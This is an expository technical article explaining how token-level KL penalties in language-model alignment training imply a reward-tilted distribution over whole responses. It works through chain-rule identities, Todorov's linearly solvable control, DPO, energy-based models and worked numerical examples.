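# What token-level KL regularization implies about the whole-response distributions of aligned models

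## Responses, tokens and the KL penalty

Developers align a language model by training it towards responses with high scores, which are meant to reflect what people prefer. If they train on the score alone, the model tends to drift into text that scores well but reads badly, with repeated phrases or sudden switches of language. To limit this drift, they subtract a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, describes a KL penalty as the most popular regularizer as of 2026.

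A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and training software usually computes the KL penalty token by token as well. But people read whole responses, and penalizing token-level departures from the reference model also affects how likely each whole response is. Some responses become more likely than they were under the reference model and others less, by a rule that is not obvious and that developers usually don't spell out. The simplest rule would be that the trained model keeps the reference model's distribution over responses and changes it only on account of reward. Whether that rule holds depends on details of the penalty, and checking it takes a few definitions and one identity about KL divergence.

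### The probability of a response

Write x for the prompt and y for the response, a complete string of tokens y_1, y_2, …, y_T. The last of these is the end token, a special symbol that marks the point where the model stops. The prefix s_t consists of the prompt and the tokens before position t. At each prefix the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it:

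π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) × π(y_2 | s_2) × … × π(y_T | s_T)

The rest of this section uses a toy example. Suppose a prompt allows three responses, "No", "Yes" and "Yes indeed". A model first chooses between "No" and "Yes". After "Yes", it chooses between the end token and "indeed". After "No" or "indeed", it always stops. The reference model gives probability 1/2 to each option at both choices. The trained model gives probability 3/4 to "Yes" at the first choice and 3/4 to "indeed" at the second.

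| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1/2 | 1/4 | −0.693 |
| Yes | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 | −0.288 |
| Yes indeed | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 0.811 |

The log-ratio in the last column is the natural log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's.

The product must include the probability of the end token. Without it, the reference model's value for "Yes" would be 1/2, which is the total probability of all responses that start with "Yes", and the three values in the column would add up to 5/4 instead of 1. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) writes the end token as a separate factor for this reason. One can leave it out only when all responses have the same length.

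Even with the end token counted, the probabilities of all finite responses need not add up to 1, because a model may run on forever. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give an example with a two-letter alphabet. After an *a*, the model writes another *a* with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes a *b*, after which it can only write more *b*'s. The finite strings then have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 goes to endless strings. Du and colleagues also prove that for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, the probabilities of finite responses do add up to 1. Even so, Malladi (2024) points out in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that a sum weighting each response by its reward may fail to converge if response length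 is unlimited and the reward is unrestricted. A cap on response length, which any real training run has, removes this problem.

### KL divergence and the chain rule

The KL divergence from one distribution to another is an expected log-ratio, and its value depends on which of the two distributions supplies the samples. Reverse KL samples from the trained model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y sampled from π

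Forward KL uses samples from the reference model and inverts the ratio. Both divergences are zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Reverse KL becomes large when the trained model puts substantial probability on responses that are very unlikely under the reference model, and it is infinite if the reference model gives any of them zero probability. If the trained model gives zero probability to a response the reference model might produce, forward KL is infinite, but reverse KL can stay finite. In the toy case, reverse KL is 0.229 nats and forward KL is 0.216 nats, where nats are the unit for natural logarithms. Alignment training mostly uses reverse KL, and "the KL penalty" below always means reverse KL.

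A single log-ratio can be negative, as two of the three in the table are, even though the average under the trained model cannot be. A token with a negative log-ratio reduces the response's total penalty.

The identity that connects tokens with responses is the chain rule for KL divergence, and the proof is short. Since the probability of a response is a product, its log-ratio is a sum:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]

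Average both sides over responses sampled from the trained model. The left side becomes the reverse KL between the two distributions over responses. On the right, take one position t and hold the prefix s_t fixed. The next token comes from π(· | s_t), so the average log-ratio at that position is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives

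KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) = E [ Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t)) ]

where E averages over prefixes sampled from the trained model. Responses of different lengths cause no trouble, since both models agree that nothing follows the end token and later positions add zero.

In the toy case, the two next-token distributions for the first word are (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with a KL divergence of 0.131. The distributions after "Yes" happen to have the same divergence, and the trained model reaches that prefix with probability 3/4. The sum is 0.131 + 3/4 × 0.131 = 0.229, which matches the figure computed from whole responses.

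The sum depends on which model the prefixes come from. If the weight on the second choice had been 1/2, the frequency with which the reference model writes "Yes", the sum would have been 0.196, which is not the KL divergence between any distributions of interest. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that changing one token's distribution also changes which prefixes appear afterwards, so the gradient of the response-level KL includes a term for those later effects as well as the direct one. A penalty that skipped the end token's log-ratio would also give the wrong value, averaging 0.359 in the toy case, because it would leave out how much less often the trained model stops after "Yes".

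### The regularized objective

With these pieces the standard objective reads, for each prompt:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here r is the reward, the average is over responses sampled from the trained model π, and the penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and as β approaches zero the objective reduces to the average reward.

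The idea came into language modelling from control theory, where researchers had studied agents penalized for departing from a default way of behaving. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it in *Sequence Tutor* to recurrent networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on data, kept a frozen copy as the default, and rewarded a second network for obeying rules of music theory or for producing drug-like molecules. The state was the tokens so far, and the action was the choice of the next token. They started from a KL divergence between distributions over whole sequences and wrote it as a sum of token log-ratios, as above.

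Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty with rewards learned from human judgments. Their modified reward was r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], whose average is the objective just given. They intended the second term to preserve variety, to keep the model within the range where the learned reward is trustworthy, and, in their story-continuation tasks, to help keep the text coherent, since labelers had judged only style. They scaled rewards to have a variance of 1 under the original model and used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. With β at 0.1, a nat of divergence lowers the modified reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation of the learned reward. Their formal setup has outputs of a fixed length, so it does not involve an end token.

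In later practice, the model receives the reward once, at the end token, and a KL penalty at every token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports this arrangement with β = 0.05, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the usual one. The penalty for token y_t is β log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]. If these penalties are weighted equally, they add up to β times the log-ratio of the response. By the chain rule, the average of this sum over responses sampled from π is β times the response-level KL, so the per-token and response-level penalties give the same objective.

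### From preferences to training: Bradley–Terry, PPO and DPO

The reward itself usually comes from comparisons. A labeler sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers by supposing that every response has a reward and that

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to make labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022)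 had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time and trained the reward model on all the pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single reward function underlies all the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways this assumption fails, such as people having cyclic preferences and annotators wanting different things. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That rate could come from labelers who share the same preferences but judge noisily, or from labelers whose preferences are consistent but differ from each other's. Pairwise comparisons alone generally can't distinguish these cases. One can still take the reward as given when analyzing what the KL penalty does to responses.

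Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that made this recipe standard. The current model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the software subtracts each token's KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates the net reward still to come after each prefix. The update raises the probability of tokens that led to more net reward than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. A clipping rule keeps each update small.

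Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does away with both the reward model and the sampling. It relies on the fact that the regularized objective has a known optimum, the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

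where Z(x) is a normalizing constant that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the trained model itself, averaged over pairs in which labelers preferred y_w to y_l:

Loss = −E log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. With β = 1, the trained model in the toy case gives "Yes indeed" an implicit reward of 0.81 and "No" an implicit reward of −0.69. The gap of 1.50 corresponds to an 82% preference for "Yes indeed". If a labeler chose "Yes indeed", the loss on that pair is 0.20.

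The DPO loss contains no KL divergence. It is connected to the KL penalty only through the formula for the optimal policy, which gives a distribution over whole responses.

### One action or many

DPO's derivation treats the whole response as a single action, while PPO treats each token as an action. Malladi traces this division to the early papers, in which Jaques and colleagues took the token view and Ziegler and colleagues the whole-response view. But some papers mix the two. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) defines the reward for the entire summary, then runs PPO with each token as a time step. The InstructGPT paper calls its setting a "bandit environment", meaning a one-shot choice, and in the same paragraph adds a KL penalty at each token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this mixture an "interesting contradiction".

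The objective is the same whether we treat a response as one action or as T token-level actions, provided nothing discounts or reweights the per-token terms. The choice of action does affect the algorithm. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the whole response is the natural action because only complete responses receive a reward. In their experiments on dialogue and summarization, modelling it that way preserved performance with a simpler algorithm. The choice can also affect the target distribution if an algorithm solves a separate regularized problem at each prefix. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, compares a response-level and a token-level improvement step and shows that their target distributions differ in general.

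### The equal-reward test

We can now state exactly the rule suggested at the outset, that training changes the reference distribution only because of reward. A response-level prior is a fixed distribution over responses such that, for every reward function r, the optimum is that distribution reweighted by exp(r/β) and normalized. If the prior could depend on the reward function, the definition would be trivial, because we could divide any training optimum by exp(r/β), normalize, and call the result a prior.

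If the reward is constant, a model maximizes the objective above by matching the reference model, which makes the KL penalty zero. So if a response-level prior exists, it is the reference model's distribution over responses.

That gives a check, the equal-reward test, that doesn't require knowing the normalizing constant. If the reference model is the prior and two responses to the same prompt have equal reward, the same factor exp(r/β) multiplies both of their reference probabilities, so the optimum must keep the reference model's odds between them. Suppose "Yes" and "Yes indeed" have the same reward in the toy case. The reference model gives them equal probability, but the trained model makes "Yes indeed" three times as likely as "Yes", so it fails the test.

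The test applies to the optimum of an objective, so a real model can fail it because training stopped too early. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with an estimate of the optimum and found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, but more training closed most of that gap. If the optimum itself fails for even one pair of responses, the reference model is not the response-level prior. Passing is weaker evidence, because an optimum could keep the reference model's odds for every equal-reward pair and still respond to differences in reward by some factor other than exp(r/β).

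## Linearly solvable control and the tilted response distribution

DPO starts from an optimum called the tilted distribution, which is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β) and normalized. Its formula gives the probability of a whole response, but a language model generates one token at a time. We can use a result from control theory that predates large language models to find the next-token probabilities the model needs at each prefix to produce this distribution over responses.

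### Todorov's control problem

In a control problem, a system moves from state to state and a controller tries to steer it cheaply. Usually the controller picks from a fixed set of actions, and each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. In 2006, Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, gave the controller much more freedom. Left alone, the system moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s), the passive dynamics. The controller may replace p with any distribution u(s′ | s), as long as u gives zero probability to moves that p rules out. Each step then costs

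q(s) + KL(u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s))

where q(s) is the cost of being in state s and the KL divergence is the cost of interfering.

Todorov described the second term as a price. Before each step, the controller sets a price of log [u(s′ | s) / p(s′ | s)] for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is negative for states it has made less likely, so it collects money when one of them occurs. The average payment is the KL divergence. Alignment software subtracts the same log ratio, multiplied by β, for each token.

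Todorov's lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014) illustrate the trade-off with a coin. Suppose heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the controller can bias a fair coin. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails gives a KL divergence cost of log 2, or 0.693. Reducing the probability of heads to 0.27 gives the lowest total cost, 0.380.

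With many steps, the controller also has to consider where each move leads. Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, including all future KL costs. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states after it:

v(s) = min over u of { q(s) + Σ_s′ u(s′ | s) [ log (u(s′ | s) / p(s′ | s)) + v(s′) ] }

In most control problems someone has to search for this minimum at every state. Todorov solved for it with Lagrange multipliers, and his slides give a shorter route. Define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)). Then v(s′) is −log z(s′), and the expression in square brackets becomes log [u(s′ | s) / (p(s′ | s) z(s′))]. Its average under u would be a KL divergence if the products p(s′ | s) z(s′) added up to 1. They generally don't, so call their sum N(s) and divide by it:

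v(s) = min over u of { q(s) − log N(s) + KL( u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) z(·) / N(s) ) }

Only the KL term depends on u, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions match. The optimal control is therefore

u*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / N(s)

What remains of the Bellman equation is v(s) = q(s) − log N(s), or, after changing signs and exponentiating,

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

The equation no longer contains a minimization, and the unknown desirabilities appear only in a weighted sum. It is therefore linear in z, which is why Todorov called these problems linearly solvable.

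### From states to prefixes

To apply this to text, we can divide the regularized objective by β, which doesn't change which model is optimal. The objective is then the average of r/β minus the KL divergence, and maximizing it is Todorov's problem with rewards in place of costs.

| Control problem | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State s | Prefix |
| Passive dynamics p | Next-token distribution of the reference model |
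| Controlled dynamics u | Next-token distribution of the trained model |
| Running cost q | Zero until the response ends |
| Final cost | −r(x, y)/β |

Text generation fits the framework unusually well. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) identifies the framework's key restriction, which is that any outcome the controller can produce must also be possible by chance, and vice versa. A robot can easily violate this, since its motors may push in some directions and random disturbances in others. A language model's next state is the current prefix plus one token, and different tokens give different prefixes. Choosing a distribution over tokens is therefore the same as choosing one over next states, and the KL divergence is the same for both. The reference model normally gives every token a positive probability, so any token the policy can choose is also possible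 by chance.

Generation also never returns to an earlier prefix. We can therefore compute desirabilities backwards, starting from finished responses. Write sa for the prefix s followed by the token a. Then

z(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) for a finished response y

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) z(sa) for an unfinished prefix s

Substituting the second equation into itself until every response is finished shows that z(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations of s. At the prompt, this average is over all responses and equals the normalizing constant Z(x).

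The soft value of a prefix s is V(s) = β log z(s). It is the highest value the model can achieve for the expected reward from s minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model over the rest of the response. When β is very large, the KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, so V(s) is close to the reference model's average reward from s. As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the highest reward still reachable from s.

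Todorov's optimal control now becomes a rule for the next token:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) z(sa) / z(s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( [V(sa) − V(s)] / β )

The optimal model makes a token more likely than the reference model does if the token raises the soft value, and less likely if the token lowers it. The model adds V(sa)/β to the reference model's logit for each token a, where logits are the unnormalized scores that a network turns into token probabilities. *Spectral Souping* (2026) gives this logit form of the rule for the more general case where individual tokens can earn rewards. A token's reward is added to the soft value of the next prefix, so V(sa) becomes r(s, a) + V(sa).

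The rule also implies that, at the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio equals the change in soft value that the token causes. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) builds a training algorithm on this relation. The algorithm computes each token's value from the policy's log-ratio plus a learned value for the prefix, and fits the result to observed returns. In summarization and dialogue experiments with policies of about a billion parameters, it optimized the regularized objective about as well as PPO.

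### The telescoping product

The probability of a response under the optimal model is the product of its token probabilities:

π*(y | x) = [π_ref(y_1 | s_1) z(s_2)/z(s_1)] × [π_ref(y_2 | s_2) z(s_3)/z(s_2)] × … × [π_ref(y_T | s_T) z(y)/z(s_T)]

The desirability of each intermediate prefix appears twice, in the numerator of one factor and the denominator of the next, so it cancels. Only the first and last desirabilities survive. The first is Z(x) and the last is exp(r(x, y)/β), which leaves

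π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This argument holds for any reward function, so the reference model's distribution is the response-level prior for the standard objective, and the optimum passes the equal-reward test. Dvijotham and Todorov derived the same formula for the trajectories of a controlled system, where the desirability of the starting state corresponds to Z(x).

There is also a proof that ignores tokens. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, treat the response as a single choice and rewrite the objective as a KL divergence from the tilted distribution. Keeping track of the constant gives, for every model π,

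E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The right side is largest exactly when π equals π*. Any other model lowers the objective by exactly β times that model's reverse KL from the tilted distribution. The chain rule already showed that the token and response versions of the objective are equal, so the two proofs had to agree. The longer proof is still useful because it gives the next-token rule and shows which step fails if the penalty changes.

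The word "prior" comes from another use of the same algebra. Dvijotham and Todorov note that statisticians had already used this minimization to characterize Bayesian updating. If p is a prior and exp(−v) is the likelihood of some evidence, the distribution that minimizes KL divergence from p plus expected v is the Bayesian posterior. In alignment, the reference model acts as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The formula holds even if the reward isn't evidence about anything. A larger β corresponds to weaker evidence.

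### A worked tree

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1. The first token is A or B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After A, the response ends with a1 (probability 0.9, reward 0) or a2 (probability 0.1, reward 3). After B, the only ending is b, which has a reward of 1.

Working backwards from the endings:

z(A) = 0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(3) = 0.900 + 2.009 = 2.909

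z(B) = exp(1) = 2.718

Z = 0.5 × 2.909 + 0.5 × 2.718 = 2.813

The optimal model starts with A with probability 0.5 × 2.909/2.813, or 0.517. After A, it writes a2 with probability 2.009/2.909, or 0.691, and a1 with probability 0.309. Multiplying along each path gives a1 a probability of 0.517 × 0.309 = 0.160 and a2 a probability of 0.517 × 0.691 = 0.357. The remaining 0.483 goes to b. Reweighting whole responses directly gives the same numbers:

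| Response | Reference model | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.160 |
| a2 | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.357 |
| b | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.483 |
| Total | 1 | | 2.813 | 1 |

Under the reference model, a response that starts with A usually gets no reward. The optimal model still makes A slightly more likely, because it also changes what comes after A. From A onwards, its average reward is 2.07 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.00 nats, so the soft value of A is 1.07. The soft value of B is slightly lower, at 1, because B always gets a reward of 1 and has no second choice that could add KL divergence.

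Over the whole tree, the optimal model has an average reward of 1.554 and a KL penalty of 0.520. The difference, 1.034, equals log Z. The reference model has no KL penalty, but its average reward is only 0.65. A model that always wrote a2 would get the full reward of 3, but its KL penalty would be log(1/0.05), or 2.996, leaving a net of only 0.004.

The tree is small enough to compute in full, but for real text one would have to estimate a desirability by sampling continuations from the reference model and averaging exp(r/β). Rare, highly rewarded responses make this unreliable. The ending a2 supplies 69% of z(A) but appears in only a tenth of the continuations. Ten samples would miss it 35% of the time, and the estimate of z(A) would then be 1 instead of 2.909. Zhang also notes that while the sample mean estimates Z correctly on average, its logarithm, which gives the soft value, tends to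 be too low.

Because the equation for z is linear, each response contributes to Z separately. If a1's reward rose from 0 to 1, Z would increase by 0.45 × (exp(1) − 1), or 0.773, whatever the other two responses earned. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) used this property to build controllers for new tasks out of ones already solved. If we know the desirabilities for two reward functions r_1 and r_2, we can optimize a third reward r for which exp(r/β) is the average of exp(r_1/β) and exp(r_2/β). The desirability of each prefix under r is the average of its desirabilities under r_1 and r_2. The optimal next-token distribution is a mixture of the two known ones, weighted at each prefix by their desirabilities there. This combined reward behaves like a soft maximum, so a response does well if either reward function scores it highly. The sum of two rewards has no such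 shortcut, because adding rewards multiplies their exponentials, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

### Next-token models and energy-based models

The tilted distribution is an energy-based model. Such a model gives each complete response a score R(x, y), exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores over all responses. A language model instead normalizes its next-token probabilities at every prefix. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out that this local normalization already makes the probabilities of whole sequences sum to one, so a language model has no global constant to compute.

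The score of the tilted distribution is log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, call such a model a residual energy-based model, because it multiplies an existing base distribution by an exponential correction. Any energy-based model can be written this way, but the form is convenient when a good base distribution is available.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two kinds of model match one to one if responses have a maximum length. They write the score of a response as a sum of token scores r(s, a), which is always possible, since one can put the entire score on the last token. They then define logits by

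q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_q(sa), with V_q(s) = log Σ_a exp q(s, a)

For the end token there is no next prefix, so q equals r. A language model with these logits has exactly the same distribution over responses as the energy-based model, and V_q(x) is the log of the normalizing constant. Subtracting V_q(sa) from each logit converts the language model back to the energy-based model.

This is the soft value recursion in different notation, with the reference model included in the scores. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) does this explicitly by replacing the reward r with r/β + log π_ref. The rest of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the next-token distribution spread out.

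The KL-regularized objective makes the reference model the prior by fixing the score as log π_ref + r/β. The matching alone doesn't imply this, because every distribution that gives all responses positive probability is an energy-based model for some score, including distributions that fail the equal-reward test. The matching does show that a next-token model can express this score, or any other score for complete responses, without needing a complete response as input. Some researchers have argued that training on next tokens makes models inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in reaching the exact minimum of the next-token objective, not in the objective itself, because that minimum accounts for the future through V_q.

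They tested the matching on synthetic language models with small vocabularies and short maximum lengths, where they could compute the normalizing constant exactly. Transformers of both kinds, trained on the same data, converged to the same loss, and their logits agreed after the conversion. They fitted the models to example responses, so the experiment gives little evidence about how closely reinforcement learning approaches the tilted distribution in a large model.

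Converting a language model to an energy-based model takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length. The reverse conversion takes a number proportional to the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, which is about 10^470 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens. Developers therefore train models towards the tilted distribution instead of computing it exactly, even though they can write down its formula. Blondel and colleagues describe KL-regularized reinforcement learning as distilling an energy-based model into a language model.

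### What the proof assumes

The exponential in the tilted distribution comes from the choice of reverse KL. Dai and Du consider a broad class of alternatives called f-divergences and show that only KL gives an exponential reweighting. The α-divergences, for example, reweight the base distribution by a power law. Even with a KL penalty, the token-level proof relies on several further premises:

- The penalty coefficient is the same at every position. The desirability of a prefix cancels because two neighbouring factors contain the same number. If the coefficients at those two positions were β_1 and β_2, the factors would contain exp(V/β_1) and exp(V/β_2), which don't cancel.

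- There is no discount, so later rewards and penalties count as much as earlier ones. A discount factor γ below 1 would put z(sa) to the power γ in one numerator and plain z(sa) in the next denominator. Todorov's equation for discounted problems contains such a power and is no longer linear, and Dvijotham and Todorov leave these problems out of their framework for that reason.

- The penalty is the sum of the log-ratios of all the tokens, including the end token, and so equals the log-ratio of the whole response. If the penalty were an average over tokens, the charge for an early token would depend on how much text came after it.

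- The model alone determines the next prefix. The minimization sets the probability of every next state freely, which a model can't do for the output of a search engine or another tool. Zhang gives a counterexample in which the model has only one action available, so it can't change anything, while reweighting whole trajectories would change what the environment does.

- The value of a prefix includes the KL divergence that the model will incur later. This is what makes z(s) the weighted sum of the next desirabilities, and so makes the normalizer at one prefix equal to the number used one step earlier. Zhang points out that exponentiating ordinary expected reward, which leaves out future KL costs, does not solve the same equations in general.

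- The normalizing constant Z(x) is finite. Todorov's costs are never negative, so his desirabilities never exceed 1. Rewards have no such limit, and an infinite Z(x) would leave nothing to divide by. A cap on the length of responses or an upper bound on the reward is enough to prevent this. Without either, as *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) notes for energy-based models of text in general, it is hard to tell from a model's parameters whether the constant is finite.

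The proof also assumes that the model can represent the optimum, π*. It optimizes the distribution at each prefix separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prefixes, so adjusting one distribution changes others. If the network can't match π* exactly, the best it can do is minimize its reverse KL from π*, and the resulting model need not keep the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses. The network's task is also harder than the reward model's because, as Blondel and colleagues note, its logits must account for all possible continuations given only the prefix, whereas a reward model is given the finished response.

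Blondel and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the trained model and the tilted distribution is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum response length. They also show that some transformer can make the logit errors arbitrarily small, though its internal representations have to grow with the vocabulary. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and logit errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much about individual responses. The bound assumes the worst error at every step, so the actual divergence could be far smaller.

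## What the tilted distribution preserves and where it concentrates

Suppose training reaches the tilted distribution exactly. The normalizing constant cancels when we divide one response's probability by another's, which leaves a rule for their odds:

π*(y_1 | x) / π*(y_2 | x) = [π_ref(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_2 | x)] × exp( [r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)] / β )

The smaller the reward gaps are relative to β, the closer the optimum stays to the reference model's odds. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1, by 7.4 at β = 0.05 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. With Ziegler and colleagues' settings for news summaries, a reward gap of one standard deviation also multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

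A new example with four possible responses shows the effect on a whole distribution:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.279 | 0.072 | 0.00000001 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.379 | 0.268 | 0.0001 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.309 | 0.594 | 0.900 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.100 |
| Effective number | | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

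The effective number in the last row is the exponential of the entropy. It equals 4 if all four responses are equally likely and 1 if only one ever occurs.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's odds

Lowering β moves probability from A and B to C and D, but C stays nine times as likely as D in every column because they have the same reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the odds between any two responses with the same reward are the same under the optimal model as under the reference model. It follows that the KL divergence between the two models equals the KL divergence between their distributions of reward.

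The optimal model therefore keeps any bias in the reference model that the reward doesn't correct. Suppose the reference model refers to a surgeon in a story as "he" nine times as often as "she", and the reward model scores both versions the same. The optimal model has the same nine-to-one ratio, whatever the value of β. To make the two versions equally likely, the reward for the rarer one would have to be higher by β log 9, which is 0.11 at β = 0.05.

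Automatic checks of mathematics and code often give a reward of 1 to correct responses and 0 to all others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with such rewards, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference model conditioned on the response being correct. If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, the tilted distribution is correct 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1, so lowering β further barely changes it. Its KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats, however small β becomes.

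### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that Bayesian updating best describes what this training does. In their view, the tilted distribution is the posterior and training is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of simpler distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL from it.

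This separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. A developer who wants a model that never curses can define the target as the reference model conditioned on not cursing. The developer can then sample from that target without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding those that contain a curse. Korbak and colleagues also argue that matching a target distribution explains the success of KL-regularized training better than maximizing reward does. Maximizing reward alone produces a degenerate model, while minimizing forward KL to a target, which is not reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to those of KL-regularized training.

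Some properties of Bayesian updating carry over exactly. Two responses with equal reward keep the same relative odds they had under the reference model, and a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. If a developer trains to the optimum for one reward and then uses the result as the reference model for a second reward, the order of the two rewards doesn't change the final target.

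But the reward is not a likelihood, because nobody has observed anything whose probability is exp(r/β). We can define an event, such as "this response is optimal", and give it a probability proportional to exp(r/β), but the developer still chooses β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that labelers prefer the better response 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.01, the same gap multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 22,000. Halving β has the same effect as updating twice on the same reward, which in Bayesian inference would be the mistake of counting evidence twice. The "posterior" probability of a response therefore can't be read as confidence that it is the best one.

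Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Tilted distributions follow this square-root relationship if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The tilt then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This would explain the observation only if a training run also passes close to the tilted distributions for larger values of β on its way to the final one.

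They also say the Bayesian structure preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. Whether it does depends on β, because strong enough evidence makes any posterior narrow.

### Whether the optimum itself collapses

Many researchers have found that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, an effect known as mode collapse. In their ICLR 2026 paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfect training would often cause mode collapse. They call a distribution multimodal if it gives all high-reward responses high probability, and they describe two common settings in which the tilted distribution is not multimodal.

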